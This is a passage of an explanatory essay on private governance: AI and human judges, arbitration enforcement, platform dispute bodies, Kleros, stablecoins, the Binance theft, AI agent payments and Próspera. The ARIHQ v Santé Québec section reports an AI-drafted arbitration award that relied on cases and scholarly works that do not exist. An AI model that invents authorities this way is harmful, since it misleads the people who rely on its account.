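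The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two friends was more sympathetic to make eight versions of the case. They ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, and it gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

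Carelessness does not explain all of the judges' departures from the law. They applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent, perhaps because they thought the cap unfair to a disfigured victim. The South Dakota test also leaves room for judgment, so some of the answers counted as wrong in the experiment may have been defensible. Posner and Saran point out that courts have often developed the law by departing from its letter, and a judge who never does so might make the law worse over time. This matters less in commercial arbitration, because companies usually want their contracts applied as written.

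*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy. If three judges give one, three and eight years for the same crime, a program that always gives four years matches their average, whether or not four years is the right sentence.

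Hard cases are more difficult to score because competent judges disagree about the answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model's verdict depends on the skill of the advocates. In the study, AI advocates of differing quality argued both sides of 15 appeals before AI judges. The human judges had split on all 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A good judge has to be open to argument without giving the case to whoever argues best. A model that is too easy to persuade gives an unfair advantage to the party with the better lawyer or AI.

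A company that knows which AI model will decide its case can also test a thousand versions of its argument on that model and file the most successful one, which it couldn't do with a human judge. Its opponent can do the same, but a bank with hundreds of similar disputes has far more reason to invest in this than a customer with one. An error in a widely used model would also recur in every similar case, whereas different human judges tend to make different mistakes.

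All these experiments gave the model a complete file. None required it to question a hesitant witness or discover that a document was missing, so their results are most relevant to disputes that depend on documents, the kind the American Arbitration Association has started with. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that AI was unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

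### What state courts do with an award

The winner of an arbitration has to ask a state court to confirm the award before the court will seize the loser's assets. The New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, extends enforcement across borders, so a company that wins an arbitration in Singapore can collect from a debtor's assets in Brazil. Courts may refuse to enforce an award on only a few grounds, for instance if there was no valid agreement to arbitrate, the loser had no chance to present a case, the procedure was not the one the parties had agreed, or enforcement would violate public policy.

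Courts do not usually overturn an arbitration award because of an ordinary mistake. Perkins Coie describes a case in which an arbitrator awarded legal fees without noticing that the two sides had already agreed to bear their own costs for part of the dispute. A US appeals court let the award stand despite the clear factual error. This light review keeps arbitration quick, and it means a court would not normally check an AI's reasoning either. Challenges to awards written by software have focused instead on whether the arbitrator really made the decision.

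*LaPaglia v. Valve* raised that question but did not answer it. John LaPaglia brought antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. According to Esports Legal News (2025), the hearing took ten days in December 2024 and the final written arguments arrived on 23 December. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had mentioned an upcoming trip to the Galápagos. He rejected all the claims on 7 January 2025, the day he was due to leave.

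In April, LaPaglia's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) asked a federal court in California to throw out the award, arguing that Saydah had outsourced the decision to AI. The petition said that the award cited untrue facts that nobody had presented at the hearing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) notes that it also relied on ChatGPT's assessment that AI had probably written the award, which is poor evidence because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI text. Valve replied that the court had no jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Arbitrator’s Possible AI Use Behind Motion To Vacate Video Game Award* (2025). On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Saydah had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

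A Canadian court did rule on the question in April 2026. In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a care provider and its association claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the province's health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. The Superior Court of Québec found that the cases and scholarly works central to the arbitrator's reasoning did not exist. It set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has annulled an award because AI drafted it.

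The result may well have been right. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court considered the 90-day deadline valid and would not have annulled the award for a legal error alone. It annulled the award because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and that person had handed over part of the job without checking the outcome. The court added that AI assistance does not by itself invalidate an award.

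Parties could weaken this objection by agreeing in advance that software will decide, but some countries don't allow that. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic arbitration to be a natural person. The American Arbitration Association's procedure is less vulnerable to both the objection and such laws, because the parties consent to the tool and a human signs the award.

### Platforms that control the account

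Online marketplaces rarely need a court to enforce their decisions because they already control the money and the accounts. In the early 2010s eBay handled about 60 million disputes a year, and software settled most of them without involving an employee. If a buyer complains that a camera never arrived and the seller can't prove delivery, the marketplace refunds the buyer and recovers the money from the seller. A seller who keeps losing disputes may lose the account, so q is high for anyone who can't easily open another one.

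No other private system decides as many disputes as cheaply as eBay's, but eBay can enforce its decisions only within its own marketplace. It can refund the price of a faulty heater, but it can't make the seller pay for a house fire the heater caused. eBay also earns its fees from the people it judges, and may favour the side whose business it more wants to keep.

Social media companies have the same control over accounts, but the dispute is often between a user and the company itself. An outside judge then has to get the company to act against its own decision. Three kinds of private court have tried to solve or avoid this problem.

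#### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that Meta created and funded the board. The money goes through a trust so that Meta can't easily punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but only to consider its wider recommendations.

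Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases. In 2023 users sent it nearly 400,000 appeals, and it published 53 decisions. That June it ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, because the board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but declined to suspend the accounts, which was the more important decision.

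#### The EU's dispute settlement bodies

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to take content disputes to independent bodies, usually for free, with platforms paying most of the cost. States certify these private bodies, and in Germany the regulator Bundesnetzagentur does so (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight countries in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

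One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board. In the year to March 2026, users submitted more than 24,000 disputes and the centre made over 10,200 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72 percent of those decisions, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. The centre could review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. Users with strong complaints are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

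Winning a case often changes nothing. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Meta's record on suspensions is especially poor. It supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 disputes the centre accepted about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Eder and colleagues report that at User Rights, a German body, the final status of the content matched the body's assessment in nearly 90 percent of TikTok cases but only about 13 percent of Meta cases. Some of them work for User Rights and so have an interest in better cooperation from platforms, but that does not explain the gap between two companies under the same law. Legislators could close the gap by making the decisions binding. The European Commission can already fine a platform up to 6 percent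 of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but ignoring a non-binding decision is not automatically a breach.

The platforms' own appeal systems are much larger. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent. These reversals took effect because the company that decided the appeal also controlled the account.

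#### Kleros

Kleros, an online system for deciding disputes by jury, takes control of the disputed money in advance so that it doesn't have to rely on the loser to pay. The parties deposit the money in a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's own tokens, and the system selects jurors from this group at random. The jurors examine the evidence and vote, and the program pays the winner automatically. Jurors who voted with the majority receive tokens from those who didn't.

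The caseload is small. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, puts the total at more than 4,000 cases, and Kleros (2025) announced the hundredth case on a test version of its new system in September 2025. Many disputes are about blockchain matters, such as whether a token belongs on a list.

The payment rule rewards jurors for agreeing with one another, which is only a rough proxy for being right. Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) reports that jurors who can see earlier votes may simply copy them, and describes a proposal to hide votes until everyone has voted. AI could undermine that remedy. If most jurors put the evidence to the same language model, they will agree without seeing each other's votes, even when the model is wrong.

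Kleros rulings are always carried out on money already in the program, but Kleros has no power over anything else. It can't evict a tenant or collect a debt from someone who never made a deposit. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) therefore presents it as a complement to courts rather than a substitute. In a Mexican rental dispute, a human arbitrator adopted a Kleros jury's verdict, and in 2021 the landlord got a state court to enforce the award.

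## Private money: stablecoins, Bitcoin and payments by AI agents

Two forms of private money, stablecoins and Bitcoin, also run on blockchains like the one Kleros uses. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a state currency, usually backed by reserves. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, has neither reserves nor an issuing company. Nearly all stablecoins are promises to pay US dollars, and few people use Bitcoin for everyday payments, so neither has replaced state money as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected private "cybermoney" to do.

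### Who controls each part of money

Money needs a unit of account, in which people state prices and debts. Someone or something has to issue the money. Holders may be able to redeem it, that is, exchange it at a fixed rate for another kind of money. Settlement makes a payment final. Someone may also have the power to freeze or seize a balance.

| | Bank deposit | Dollar stablecoin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
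| Unit of account | The state's currency | The US dollar | Its own unit, though sellers usually set prices in state money |
| Issuance | Licensed banks, mostly when they lend | A company, when it receives dollars | Software, up to 21 million coins |
| Redemption | The bank, at face value | The company, at face value for approved customers | Nobody |
| Settlement | The central bank's books, for payments between banks | A blockchain | A blockchain |
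| Freezing or seizing | The bank, on official orders | The company, by choice or on official orders | Nobody on the ledger, but states can seize keys or order exchanges to act |

A company that issues a dollar stablecoin controls who gets new tokens and can freeze existing ones, but it has no influence over what a dollar buys. If American prices rise by 5 percent, its tokens buy about 5 percent less.

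Bitcoin is much more independent, and no government has managed to stop it. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, the work of checking payments in return for new coins. It hosted nearly half of the world's mining at the time. The network's computing power fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year as mining grew elsewhere.

Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, propose this kind of shared record as a basis for government as a whole, an idea that has also drawn crypto investors to private zones. A bitcoin exists only on its ledger, so changing the ledger is enough to transfer it. That isn't true of physical property such as a gold mine, which is Hope and Ludlow's own example. A ledger can record who owns the mine but can't remove a trespasser. They accept that private governance would still have to enforce its decisions.

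### How a stablecoin is issued, redeemed and run on

Suppose a trading firm wants a million tokens of USDC, a stablecoin from the American company Circle. The firm passes an identity check and wires $1 million to Circle's bank. Circle creates a million tokens at the firm's blockchain address and puts the dollars into bank deposits, short-term US government debt and similar assets. The firm can then sell the tokens to people who never deal with Circle. To redeem tokens, the firm sends them back to Circle, which destroys them and wires the dollars. Until then, the reserves earn interest, about $40,000 a year at 4 percent.

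Most stablecoin holders can't redeem their tokens directly with the issuer. Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, USDT, sets a minimum redemption of $100,000. Smaller holders sell their tokens on an exchange. If the price there drops to 99 cents, a large firm can buy tokens and redeem them for a dollar each. This buying pushes the price back up as long as traders trust the reserves.

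Suppose an issuer has 100 one-dollar tokens outstanding but only $95 of sound assets. If it closed immediately and divided the assets equally, holders would get 95 cents per token. If it keeps paying a full dollar on request, the first 95 tokens are redeemed in full and the last 5 are worth nothing. Anyone who suspects even a small shortfall therefore has a reason to redeem before everyone else. A rush can also increase the loss. If the issuer has to sell its assets quickly at a 10 percent discount, it raises only $85.50, and about 15 tokens are worth nothing.

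USDC had a scare of this kind in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, a regulated US bank, failed while holding $3.3 billion of Circle's roughly $40 billion in reserves. Even a total loss of that deposit would have left about 92 cents in reserves per token, but USDC briefly traded below 88 cents. The US government ended the scare by guaranteeing all the bank's deposits, and USDC recovered.

### Singleness, elasticity and integrity

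The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, judges private money by three tests. Its *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) concluded that stablecoins fall short on them, and its *Anchoring trust in money* (2026) develops the argument. Central banks and stablecoin companies both have an obvious interest in whether stablecoins pass.

Singleness means that every dollar is worth the same, whoever issued it, so people accept it without checking the issuer. A $100 transfer between two American banks arrives as $100 because the banks settle in central bank money. Stablecoins have no such common settlement, and their market prices drift from a dollar, usually slightly. Even a single stablecoin such as USDT is a separate asset on each blockchain, and tokens sent to the wrong chain can be permanently lost.

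Stablecoin companies reply that large holders can redeem at face value and that the price gaps are normally tiny. They also point to March 2023, when large depositors at Silicon Valley Bank needed a government rescue too. Private bank money, then, does not naturally hold its face value either. It comes closer than stablecoins do because central banks and deposit insurance support the banks.

Elasticity is the ability to supply more money when payments require it. A bank can lend a builder $50,000 by crediting the builder's account, and it can borrow from the central bank if it runs short when the builder pays suppliers. A stablecoin issuer must receive $50,000 before it creates 50,000 tokens. Supporters consider this a strength, because an issuer that doesn't lend is less likely to fail, and banks can continue to provide credit. This is a good argument for using stablecoins to make payments,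 but a weak one for replacing banks with them, because it relies on banks to provide credit.

The third test, integrity, concerns money laundering and other crime. Anyone can hold stablecoins in a wallet without an identity check, and the BIS finds that stablecoins account for a significant share of illicit activity on blockchains. The industry answers that public ledgers make stolen funds easier to trace than stolen cash, and that issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis, a firm that traces crypto payments for companies and police, estimates that crime accounts for less than 1 percent of crypto transactions by value, though this counts only the crime it has identified. The BIS welcomes the freezes but argues that they can't replace routine checks on payments.

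Private firms have sometimes produced a degree of singleness themselves. When many American banks printed their own notes, the Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system for New England from 1825 to 1858. It judged the quality of the notes and stamped those of failed banks with red ink. The BIS took its large profits as a sign that clearing notes is a natural monopoly. Competition between many issuers led customers to rely on one dominant firm, as with Nozick's protection agencies. A public central bank later took over the work.

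### The market and the GENIUS Act

The supply of dollar stablecoins was $289 billion on 12 November 2026, down $14.86 billion in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). This was the steepest 30-day fall since May 2022. USDT and USDC made up about 85 percent of the total. Trackers count different tokens, but the market was clearly not growing quickly. Three weeks earlier, Perly Charts' *The dollar float* had put supply at $298 billion, only 0.4 percent more than a year before.

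The BIS estimates that stablecoin transfers totaled $28 trillion in 2025, including transfers between wallets with the same owner. The largest American wholesale payment systems settle more than that in three business weeks. Most stablecoin use is crypto trading.

Tokens pegged to the dollar make up 99.4 percent of stablecoins backed by state currencies. Their reserves help finance the US government. Tether reported about $141 billion in Treasury debt and other short-term exposure in early 2026, according to WorldbyFlow's *Stablecoin Market Size and US Treasury Reserve Holdings* (2026), an automated research summary. That is roughly a fifth of China's Treasury holdings.

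The GENIUS Act gave these companies a US federal legal framework in July 2025. Issuers need approval and must hold a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every token. They must publish redemption policies, and if they go bankrupt, token holders have a priority claim on the reserves. Issuers must also be able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. The law therefore lets companies supply the tokens under rules that the state sets and can enforce.

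Stablecoin issuers cannot pay interest to holders, though exchanges may still offer rewards. The ban protects banks from losing deposits. In a BIS example, households move $100 from their bank accounts into stablecoins, and the issuer buys $75 of Treasury bills from investment funds and $25 from banks. The funds deposit their $75 at the banks, but large investors like these move their money faster than households, so the banks' funding is less stable.

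The Act gave regulators until July 2026 to write the detailed rules, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. The regulator of national banks proposed rules in February 2026. Tether moved its headquarters to El Salvador in 2025, so USDT's place in the American market will depend on whether US officials accept El Salvador's regulation as comparable. From July 2028, American exchanges may not sell tokens that don't qualify.

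### Libra: regulators stop a company

Facebook announced a more ambitious currency, Libra, in June 2019. It would have had its own blockchain and a value based on a basket of currencies, so it could have become a new unit of account. Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users, and Libra's 28 founding partners included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal.

Governments stopped Libra without passing a law against it. France's finance minister said he could not allow Libra's development on European soil. In October 2019, two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that joining Libra would bring more scrutiny of their other payment businesses, and all three withdrew within days. The remaining partners switched their focus to tokens tied to single currencies and renamed the project Diem. In January 2022, they sold its technology to a small Californian bank. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey,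 said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

Libra was vulnerable to threats because its partners already had licences and customers to lose. Bitcoin has no such partners, so the same threats would have had less effect on it. American officials have since accepted company tokens denominated in dollars, but they remain wary of technology companies. Under the GENIUS Act, a listed company outside finance needs the unanimous approval of a committee of officials to issue a stablecoin.

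### El Salvador: a state tries Bitcoin

El Salvador, which has used the US dollar since 2001, made bitcoin legal tender as well in September 2021. The law required businesses to accept it, and the government offered $30 in bitcoin to everyone who downloaded its wallet app. In February 2022 the economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households. Most people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus, and only about a fifth of firms accepted bitcoin.

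Bitcoin's price swings make it awkward to use for wages and shop prices. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it lost about half its dollar value. A shop that kept its October takings in bitcoin until February would have had only about half as many dollars to pay its suppliers.

In January 2025, under a $1.4 billion loan deal with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador's legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary and stopped letting people pay taxes in it. The government kept its own bitcoin. The experiment is good evidence that legal status and a cash bonus are not enough to create a currency. It is weaker evidence about countries with high inflation, because Salvadorans already had dollars.

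### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance says the hackers spent five months preparing (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, and interviewed him several times for a company that did not exist. He then downloaded a "coding test" that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials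 to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes payments. They emptied five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to others.

The intruders used the AI tool to move through the company, but they also relied heavily on deception and stolen credentials. The theft also shows that giving AI tools broad access to systems that hold money is dangerous, because whoever takes over an employee's computer may be able to use the tools too.

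Private companies responded quickly to the Binance theft. Ari Redbord of the tracing firm TRM Labs said that Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Binance covered customers' losses from its own reserves, and Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reported on 12 November that the exchange had replaced everything.

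The rest of the money was much harder to stop. The thieves converted most of it into ether, which, like bitcoin, has no company that can freeze it. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of the tracing firm Elliptic thought it more likely that ordinary automation under human supervision had made the transfers than an AI agent. The FBI published the thieves' wallet addresses and asked the industry to block them, but several trading platforms replied that they could not because they were decentralised.

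Public investigators were involved from the start. The Secret Service says it helped identify and freeze funds within minutes. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that by 23 November the United States had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, a little under half of what the hackers took.

Freezing money doesn't settle who owns it. Stone (2026), in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*, reports that the US government has asked a court for ownership of coins that Circle had already frozen, and a judge will decide who has a valid claim. Private companies did much of the urgent work, but they needed a state to settle ownership. Neither the companies nor the US government could easily reach thieves protected by another state.

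### AI agents with wallets

An AI agent can't open a bank account in its own name because it isn't a legal person, but it can hold the secret key to a blockchain address. For example, an agent using x402, a payment system that the exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, might request weather data from a website. The site returns a price and an address, the agent sends two cents in USDC, and the site releases the data. A card payment would make little sense because the fixed fee alone can be 30 cents.

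Measured x402 volumes are tiny. In March 2026, the data firm Artemis counted about 131,000 x402 payments a day, worth roughly $28,000 a day together, and judged about half of them artificial, such as tests. The BIS estimates that stablecoin transfers averaged about $77 billion a day in 2025, more than two million times as much.

Volumes may have grown since then, because more companies now offer the tools. In August, Binance, the exchange in the October theft, released Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) warns that Agent OS has no built-in loss limits, so users have to set their own. The OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a similar product that works on more than 25 blockchains.

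Visa and Mastercard have also built ways for agents to pay by card, so agents don't have to use private money. A customer whose agent books the wrong flight may care more about getting a refund than about a low fee. Agents that pay in USDC are still using a dollar token that its issuer, Circle, can freeze.

AI could weaken one practical reason for using a single currency by making competing private currencies easier to use. Few shoppers would check the reserves behind ten different tokens before buying lunch, but an agent could check them all and convert between them in a second. People would still have a reason to keep their accounts in state money, because they would owe taxes, and usually rent and loan repayments, in it. Agents could also make runs on private currencies faster. If thousands of agents detected the same shortfall in a token's reserves, they might redeem enough tokens to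 exhaust the reserves before human holders learned of the problem.

AI also makes it cheaper to check customers and look for suspicious payments. According to crypto.news, Binance claims that AI lets it process a hundred times as many identity checks, and that its systems blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can know how much of that money criminals would otherwise have obtained.

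Criminals save money too. Binance's researchers estimated that scams using AI are 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes another scheme that the FBI attributes to North Korea, in which thieves hijacked messaging apps and used deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months.

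Mistakes by defensive AI can also be expensive. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI to review the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallet, but the AI missed a flaw that let attackers steal more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Wallets also depend on cryptography, in which AI models have begun to find weaknesses. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, so cheaper fraud threatens bitcoin holders more than bank customers.

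### Dollar tokens in countries with weak currencies

Stablecoins can weaken a small state's currency without replacing state money in general. Someone in a country with high inflation can now hold digital dollars on a phone, even if the government doesn't let local banks offer dollar accounts. The BIS calls this "stablecoin dollarisation" and finds that it seems to increase under the same conditions as ordinary dollar saving, such as high inflation and government debt problems.

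Flows into stablecoins were broadly similar in countries with and without limits on cross-border use, so restrictions may not stop them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data are poor and governments may impose limits where demand is already high.

The local government loses income as well as control. If people exchange the equivalent of $1 billion in local banknotes for stablecoins, and the central bank had been earning 5 percent on the assets behind those notes, the state loses $50 million a year. The stablecoin company earns interest on its own reserves instead, much of it from the US Treasury. Local interest rates also affect less of the country's savings, and the American government gains a way to have savings held in stablecoins frozen.

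If shops and employers also switched to dollar tokens and kept using them after a ban, that state would lose its monopoly over money. The United States and companies that depend on the dollar, such as Tether and Circle, would gain much of the influence it lost.

Such a shift can be hard to undo. The BIS found that people kept a large share of their deposits in foreign currency for years after a currency crisis ended. Some countries have brought that share down, mostly by controlling inflation, borrowing less and protecting the independence of their central banks.

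## Private administration: platforms, zones and registers

Even when citizens save in dollar tokens, their government still keeps the land register, licenses taxis and decides who gets a pension. Administration of this kind consists of identifying people, keeping records, setting rules, monitoring compliance, and allocating benefits and penalties. Private bodies already do all of this for very large numbers of people, and AI has made much of the work cheap. But when a government objects, these bodies usually comply, go to court or leave.

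### What AI already does cheaply

Monitoring now takes much less work. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to sort text according to a written policy they supply. Older moderation software needed training on many labelled examples for each new rule. With a model like this, a small organisation can change its rules by editing the written policy.

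Suppose the policy and a post together come to 1,200 tokens (fragments of words), and running the model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Checking a million posts then costs $120. If people earning $15 an hour spend 30 seconds on each post, the same job costs $125,000.

Software can also help identify people. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. By mid-January the platforms had shut off about 4.7 million accounts, partly by using software that estimates age from a face or online behaviour. These estimates are rough, so a 17-year-old who looks younger may have to show a state-issued document.

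Allocation is harder to judge from outside. Researchers at the University of Oxford studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers and reported in 2025 that Uber's median share of the fare had risen from 25 to 29 percent after the company changed its pricing software. The software divided fares at little cost, but drivers could not see how it calculated the split.

AI can also draft rules in seconds, though deciding whose interests they should serve and getting people to accept them are separate problems. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) agree with Hammond that private firms adopt these tools faster than public institutions do. They add that this moves governing functions away from bodies that answer to voters. Hammond gives the shift from taxis to ride-hailing as one example of such a move.

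### From the taxi commission to the app

Before Uber arrived, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission set taxi fares, licensed drivers and capped yellow cabs at about 13,600. Uber and Lyft now match riders with drivers, set their own fares and remove drivers with poor ratings. Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation calls this a "microcosmic regime change" and says that taxis' share of New York trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years.

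The commission's trip records show that Hammond is right about the direction of the change, but that it took at least twice as long as the essay says. In January 2015 yellow and green taxis made about 14.3 million trips and Uber about 2 million, so taxis had 88 percent of the total. Five years later taxis made 6.9 million trips and the app companies 20.6 million, which reduced the taxis' share to 25 percent. By January 2025 it was about 15 percent. Many of the app trips were also new business, since monthly taxi trips fell by about 7 million between 2015 and 2020 while monthly app trips rose by more than 18 million.

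The commission still regulates the trade. Uber drivers in New York need a licence from it, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for app vehicles and set minimum pay for drivers. The companies took over dispatch, pricing and much of the disciplining of drivers, but the city kept the power to decide how many of their cars may operate.

Uber has sometimes defied a city and got the rules changed. In December 2014 it started service in Portland, Oregon, without permission. The city sued, Uber paused for a few months, and the council legalised ride-hailing the following spring. The New York Times later revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to avoid inspectors there. The program identified likely officials by clues such as credit cards linked to police credit unions, then showed them nonexistent cars in the app. A company that controls the records can hide its own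 violations from the state.

London had more success. In 2019 its transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. Uber introduced facial checks, and a court gave it a new licence in 2020. The city got Uber to identify its drivers better by threatening it with closure.

### How a platform makes and enforces rules

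A large social media platform writes its own rules and can change them overnight. In January 2025, without a user vote, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender.

Software then estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a high threshold, sends some of the doubtful ones to human reviewers or shows them to fewer users, and leaves the rest alone. A lower threshold removes more violations but also more innocent posts.

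Small error rates matter a lot at this scale. Suppose users publish a billion posts a day and 1 percent break the rules. Software that catches 90 percent of these removes 9 million. If it also removes 0.5 percent of the 990 million posts that follow the rules, nearly 5 million, then more than a third of all removals are mistakes. To cut mistakes to a tenth of removals, the software could wrongly remove only about one in a thousand of the posts that follow the rules.

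Meta's own estimate is in this range. It said that it removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. After Meta stopped searching automatically for many minor violations, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, but slightly more bullying and harassment on Facebook.

TikTok removed about 211 million videos in the first quarter of 2025, and automated systems removed 87 percent of them. It later restored about 7.5 million, or 3.6 percent. The true error rate is probably higher, because many people never appeal. In August 2025 the company announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain as it relied more on AI.

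Facebook's penalties increase with repeated violations. Under a system that Meta introduced in 2023, a seventh violation generally stops a user from posting for a day, and a tenth for 30 days. For the worst offences, Meta closes the account at once. In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of child sexual exploitation and banned, some of whom got their accounts back only after journalists asked about their cases. Losing an account is a mild penalty compared with prison, but it can close a small business that finds its customers on the platform.

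### What governments can make platforms do

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms write most of their own rules but regulates how they apply those rules. Platforms must explain content removals to users. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create and give researchers access to data, and the European Commission supervises them.

Its quickest success came in April 2024, when it threatened to suspend a TikTok feature that paid users for watching videos. TikTok itself suspended the feature within two days, and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back in the EU. The feature was new and existed in only two EU countries, so TikTok lost little by giving it up.

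X, Elon Musk's social network, has resisted for longer. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Act. It objected to paid check marks that misled users about who had verified an account, to a poor public record of advertisements, and to obstacles for researchers. X challenged the fine in court. Later in December 2025, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Act, from entering the country. The EU therefore also has to consider a platform's home government.

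Brazil took a stronger measure in August 2024, when a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X because it had refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. After about five weeks, X gave in: it blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines. Any government that controls its internet providers can do the same, though a block also cuts off law-abiding users.

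Governments find it harder to check whether a platform is telling the truth about its software. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. The Act addresses this problem by requiring platforms to let researchers see data, so X's obstruction of that access is more serious than its dispute over check marks.

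### Próspera

A private zone's rules apply to everyone inside its boundary, unlike a platform's, which apply to account holders wherever they are. The best-known recent attempt at such a zone is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Its legal history appears in the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for arbitration between foreign investors and states. CAFTA-DR is a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic.

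In 2012 Honduras's Supreme Court struck down a first law creating special regions. The next year Congress established a new kind of zone, the ZEDE, through the constitution and an ordinary law. ZEDEs could run their own administration, but national law still governed justice, defence, elections and identity documents, among other matters. The Supreme Court upheld this system in 2014.

Haiti hired contractors to work at its customs posts, but Honduras went much further and let a company design a local government. Honduras Próspera, a company registered in Delaware, had secured rights to buy 188 acres when it applied for a zone on 29 December 2017. The national committee that oversaw these zones, known as ZEDEs, certified the zone the same day.

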